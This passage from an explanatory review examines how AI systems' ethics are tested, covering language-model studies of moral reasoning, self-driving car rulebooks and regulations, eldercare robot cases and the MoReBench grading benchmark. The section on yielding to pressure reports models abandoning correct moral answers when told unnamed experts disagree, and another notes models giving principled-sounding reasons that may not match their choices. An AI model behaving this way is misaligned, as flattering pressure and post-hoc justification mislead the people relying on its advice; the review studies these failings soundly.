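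About 86% of the answers fell into stages 5 and 6, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The models used much the same style of argument for every dilemma. Most chose actions that fitted their stated reasons, but some combined stage 5 or 6 arguments with choices more typical of stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest reasoning models.

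Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound principled. This plausibly explains the uniform style. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not actions. Someone might pull the lever out of respect for every life or out of fear of being blamed, so the choice doesn't belong to a stage. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the reasons led to the choice, since a model could choose first and then find a suitable argument. A more direct test would be to change the written reasoning partway through and check whether the verdict changes.

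### Yielding to pressure

People often argue with moral advice, and a good adviser would change their mind when wrong and hold firm when right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models do this, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen3. They collected 972,000 answers to factual and moral questions. The moral questions came from the ETHICS benchmark and were not trolley cases. After a model answered, they repeated the question and claimed, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favored one of the options.

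| Change in the model's answer | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right, when the claim supported the right answer | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| From right to wrong, when the claim supported the wrong answer | 31.8% | 37.1% |

The models were more willing to change a wrong factual answer to a right one than the reverse. On moral questions, they were equally willing to change their answers in either direction, a pattern Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

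However, the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before any pressure, about what guessing would produce on questions with two options. If their answers had no relation to the benchmark's, then sorting them into "right" and "wrong" was effectively random, and the two rates would be equal however sensibly the models responded. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is also strange, because other researchers warn that models are close to the maximum on benchmarks of moral values. Converting the questions to a two-option format may have introduced errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that models can't distinguish good moral corrections from bad ones.

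Some models give way easily under pressure. GPT-4o mini abandoned 68% of its "right" moral answers under the strongest pressure, while GPT-4o abandoned 13% and Llama 3.1 70B 10%. If a model drops a verdict when someone mentions an unnamed expert, that verdict is weak evidence of what the model will recommend by the end of a conversation.

### From a single answer to a series of choices

Trolley tests usually require only one verdict, but a model working as an agent makes many decisions and sees their results. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, adapted an experiment in which people could spend their own money to reduce the electric shocks someone else received. They presented the situation to 11 models both as a single question and as a series of rounds in which the model decided each time how much to spend.

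The models kept an average of £0.36 for themselves when asked a single question, and £7.28 over a series of rounds. GPT-4o went from £0 to £8.14 and DeepSeek-V3 from £0 to £7.65, while Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in either version. When the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock, the average fell to £4.86. But people in the original experiment kept more as the situation became more real.

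The change in behavior is large, but the question also changed. In the single version, the model had to say what it would do. In the series, it had to say how much it would spend, which encourages a middling answer. GPT-4o kept exactly £10 in every run of one version, which looks more like a tendency to pick a middle amount than a considered disregard for someone's pain.

No money moved and nobody received a shock, so the experiment compares two kinds of written answer. To compare a model's verdict with its conduct, a tester would have to ask it about a dilemma, then give it a task with real tools in which the same dilemma arises unannounced.

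## What tests have been proposed instead?

Most proposed alternatives to trolley cases test a machine on something closer to its everyday work. In these tests, a self-driving car has to handle ordinary traffic sensibly, a care robot faces conflicts that arise in people's homes, and a language model has to give good reasons as well as a verdict. They can reveal abilities that a choice between two deaths does not, but someone still has to decide which situations to include and what counts as a good response.

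### Passing a stopped truck

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), De Freitas and colleagues argued that dilemmas about cars are too contrived to be of practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. In 2021 they proposed testing cars for common sense instead. When people pass a driving test, we assume that they will cope sensibly with situations the examiner didn't cover, but we can't assume this about a car. De Freitas and colleagues want its driving to be:

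- **safe**, so that it doesn't harm people or expose them to unreasonable risk
- **predictable** from the way it has driven before
- **reasonable** by ordinary standards of logic and justice
- **uniform**, with similar responses to similar situations
- **comfortable**, both physically and psychologically
- **explainable** through a simple account of cause and effect

De Freitas and colleagues also suggest ranking the rules of driving by priority, for example with safety first, traffic law second and the flow of traffic third. But suppose a truck has stopped to unload, and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. If the law always outranks the flow of traffic, the car will wait until the truck leaves. They recognize that a car also has to determine when to break a rule, and by how much.

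Two of De Freitas's co-authors had already helped design a system for this at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) treats each rule as a way of scoring possible paths. A path that obeys the rule scores 0, and worse violations get higher scores. If the rules are completely ranked, the car compares paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie. One of the paper's examples, about an obstacle in the road, applies to the stopped truck.

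| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Goes too close to the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line and swing wider | No | Yes | No |

Censi and colleagues rank not getting stuck first and path length last. If staying in the lane ranks second, the car squeezes past the truck, but if keeping a safe distance ranks second, it crosses the line and takes the shorter of the two remaining paths. A rule against collisions would rank above all of these, so the car would wait if another vehicle were coming.

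An examiner could stage this scene on a test track and vary the oncoming traffic. A harder version would vary the reason the vehicle ahead has stopped. Overtaking a truck waiting at a red light would be a serious mistake, and Waymo's cars are under investigation for passing school buses with their red lights flashing. The car has to work out why the vehicle ahead has stopped, and it can't just stop whenever it is unsure. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) describes driverless cars halting because of a slightly misplaced traffic cone, and warns that a stopped car can itself be a hazard, for example in front of a fire engine.

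A strict ranking can produce absurd results if the top rule measures risk exactly. Two paths almost never carry exactly the same collision risk, so the car would take an hour longer to reduce that risk by one in a billion. Designers can prevent this by ignoring violations below a threshold, as Censi and colleagues do with the minimum distance from an obstacle. They suggest that a car could learn that distance from local driving data, and that the priorities between rules should ideally come from national regulations based on public debate. People still have to make the value judgements, but the method makes those judgements easier to see and change.

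The ranking can also settle sacrificial dilemmas. In another of the 2019 examples, a car can't stop before hitting an obstacle and can swerve only into an oncoming vehicle. Its rulebook puts a higher priority on avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, so it hits the obstacle. In a similar experiment, the car chose a different path when both kinds of collision were ranked equally. Censi and colleagues wrote that for self-driving cars, trolley problems are "not idle philosophical speculations". A company that ranks collisions this way has decided whom its cars will endanger in some emergencies, even if it tests the cars only on stopped trucks.

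### What do people think of ordinary driving?

Testing whether driving is reasonable requires knowing what people find reasonable. Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević proposed studying this with realistic traffic scenarios that vary the driver's character, the act and the outcome. A follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), used scenes such as a parent driving a child to school. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision.

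In the first study, 457 professional ethicists rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how acceptable the driver's conduct was. About half read the scenes and the others watched videos. In the second study, 146 students watched scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much the average rating changed when each feature was good instead of bad. The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.

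| Feature | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying the traffic rule | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| Avoiding a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Character had a large effect on both groups who watched the scenes. Ethicists who read the scenes rated drivers *higher* for breaking a traffic rule, while ethicists who watched them rated drivers lower. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this. Presentation evidently still changes people's answers when the situations are ordinary, which is also a problem with trolley cases.

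The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to how the three features affected their ratings. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that designers could base a car's driving on shared judgements. This is encouraging, because the theories often disagree about trolley cases. But a designer would still have to choose between the shared judgement about the text and the opposite one about the video.

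Participants judged human drivers, so it is also unclear how the findings apply to a car, which can't be an abusive parent. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes portrayed bad drivers as strikingly cruel, which may have exaggerated the importance of character. They suggest that a car's counterpart to character might be its driving style, such as how it brakes or whether it is courteous at intersections, but they haven't tested this.

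*Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes training cars to drive as if they had *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It describes this as especially important for systems that learn by imitating human drivers. Such systems may contain no explicit rules of the kind that Himmelreich thought trolley cases required. Someone would then have to decide which drivers were wise enough to imitate.

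### What regulators test

Regulators already rely on traffic scenarios to decide whether to approve a self-driving car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force with amendments, defines three kinds:

- **Nominal scenarios** are foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other road users.
- **Critical scenarios** include very unlikely conditions, as well as problems such as heavy rain, low sun that dazzles a camera, and miscommunication.
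- **Failure scenarios** involve a fault in the driving system or another part of the vehicle.

The manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to passengers and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. A car could meet this standard by making its passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe. The definition doesn't settle how a manufacturer should distribute risk, although a separate rule forbids ranking people outside the car below its passengers.

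The UN regulations approved in June 2026 require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to UN News, manufacturers must show this through simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. But UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which includes meeting records from the UN body responsible, reports a co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the drafts relied less on strict tests with pass marks than on how a company manages safety, how it monitors its cars on the road, and its *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe.

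Draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they determine what a "competent and careful" driver would do, and does not presume that any one method is best. This flexibility has advantages over a fixed test, which companies could tune their cars to pass and which might miss good driving. For example, a car that notices a child behind a parked van and slows down early never reaches the emergency in which an examiner planned to measure its braking. However, two companies can meet the UN standard using different ideas of a competent driver, which makes their cars harder to compare.

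The UN rules also require cars to record safety-relevant data, which could give investigators some of the detail that today's crash reports leave out.

### Conflicts in the home

Ramanayake and Nallur proposed a set of cases for robots that care for older people. Dennis and colleagues describe them as ethical dilemmas in which values conflict. Such a conflict might arise if a resident has told the robot to stay out of the bathroom but then doesn't answer when it calls out. The robot could call out again, contact a relative or open the door. What it should do depends on facts such as how long the resident has been in there and whether they have fallen before.

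A case like this can test whether a robot looks for more information and tries the least intrusive option first, neither of which is possible in a standard trolley case. A suitable answer may also be easier to find. Residents will disagree about how much privacy they would give up for safety, but a robot that lives with one person can ask that person beforehand, which a car can't do with strangers on the road.

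Dennis and colleagues point out that someone still has to put the eldercare cases into a form a computer can use. As with HERA, that person could do part of the machine's work. If a modeller lists "contact a relative" among the robot's options, the test no longer shows whether the robot would have generated that option itself.

Another approach is to observe how a machine acts. Dennis and colleagues describe a benchmark made of text-based adventure games with moral annotations. A game can record an agent's conduct over many steps, including harm it does while pursuing another goal, and the agent doesn't have to be told when it faces a moral dilemma. The annotators still have to decide which actions are wrong.

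### Grading the reasons

A language model can explain its verdict, so researchers can grade the explanation. For MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues (2025), professional philosophers wrote rubrics, or marking guides, for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, explain how the scoring works:

1. A model writes an open-ended analysis of a dilemma.
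2. A second language model checks the analysis against each of the rubric's 10 to 30 criteria and answers yes or no.
3. The score combines these answers, using a weight for how important each criterion is.

The criteria cover whether the analysis identifies the relevant considerations, is clearly reasoned, helps the reader handle the dilemma and avoids harmful advice. Two models could therefore recommend different actions and both score well, which avoids much of LaCroix's objection to marking verdicts against an answer key.

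Leading models score only about 70% on MoReBench. Zhu and Lazar argue that this score understates the models' ability, because the philosophers wrote rubrics listing considerations while the models wrote essays. They asked models to write rubrics too, then measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered. The table shows some of the results for 100 dilemmas.

| Model | Score for its analysis | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by its own |
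|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than people had thought. The results suggest that models can identify most of the considerations the philosophers listed. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics and far worse at analysing the dilemmas. Writing a rubric apparently tests whether a model can list what might matter, which is easier than using those considerations to give good advice. Zhu and Lazar say that the two tasks show different abilities, and reasonably point out that a good analysis need not mention every consideration.

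They also showed how much a score can depend on the marking. They found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that rubrics be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers had not changed.

Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers'. They used GPT-5.4 to help decide which considerations were unique, and GPT-5.4's own rubrics had the highest ratio of the eleven models, at 4.44. A separate check based on similarity of wording had to give the same result, but GPT-5.4 may still have been biased toward its own rubrics.

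A good written analysis also doesn't prove that a model understands the problem. According to Zhu and Lazar, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that current tests often show moral performance at most. To establish moral competence, a tester has to do more than check that the outputs are acceptable. Their proposal is about what tests should establish, so it has no score comparable to MoReBench's.

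A tester could alter a familiar case so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, a trolley could be heading towards five people who are already dead, and a switch would send it towards one living person. A model that had only learned to save the larger group might still throw the switch. The altered case would not test whether the model could recognize a moral problem outside a written story. Zhu and Lazar cite EgoNormia, a test of social norms that uses first-person video, on which models did far worse than people.

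Other tests separate attitudes that a trolley case combines. The Greatest Good Benchmark, which Dennis and colleagues review, measures impartial concern for everyone's welfare separately from willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. Many models strongly supported impartial concern but rejected such harm. Separating the two partly addresses Kahane's complaint that trolley cases reveal little about utilitarian thinking, because a model that refuses to push the man off the footbridge might still show strong concern for distant strangers. But the benchmark compares models' preferences with people's, so it doesn't measure whether either set is right.

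### Who sets the test, and what will it miss?

Unlike trolley cases, the alternatives can include uncertainty and more than two options, and many everyday situations have answers that nearly everyone accepts. But test designers still have to choose how to score a test when values conflict.

In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025) make that choice explicit. They start from real situations that people described on Reddit, and score an action by its consequences, the intention behind it, and the principles it upholds or violates. Users can change the weight of each part. Suppose a comforting lie scores +0.6 for consequences, +0.6 for intention and −0.9 for principles. With equal weights the average is +0.1, so the lie seems acceptable. If principles count twice as much as each of the other parts, the average is −0.15 and the lie seems wrong. The three scores are the same in both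 cases, so we can't use them to decide which weights are right.

Any set of scenarios will also leave gaps, as LaCroix and Luccioni warned about ethics datasets. Ten features of a traffic scene with five settings each give almost 10 million combinations, and designers can only vary the features they think of. Some features are easy to think of only after an incident. Koopman (2023), for example, told a US House committee that driverless taxis had run over fire hoses in use and dragged downed power lines along the street.

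*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) explains that testing can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. At best, many tests can be used to estimate how likely a failure is. If a car passes *n* randomly chosen tests without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After passing 10,000 tests, the car could still fail about once in every 3,300. Koopman puts the death rate for average human drivers at about one per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo had driven by June 2026.

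That calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real driving. Regulators and researchers usually choose scenarios that seem important, which is a sensible way to find faults but doesn't directly estimate how often a car will fail on the road. Monitoring cars in use can provide some of that information, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

Software updates make old results less reliable. Dennis and colleagues warn that companies keep changing language models and their safety layers, so a later tester may not be able to reproduce a score. They recommend recording the exact version and settings and measuring how a system's behavior changes over time. Likewise, miles a car drove before a major update are weaker evidence of how it will drive afterward.
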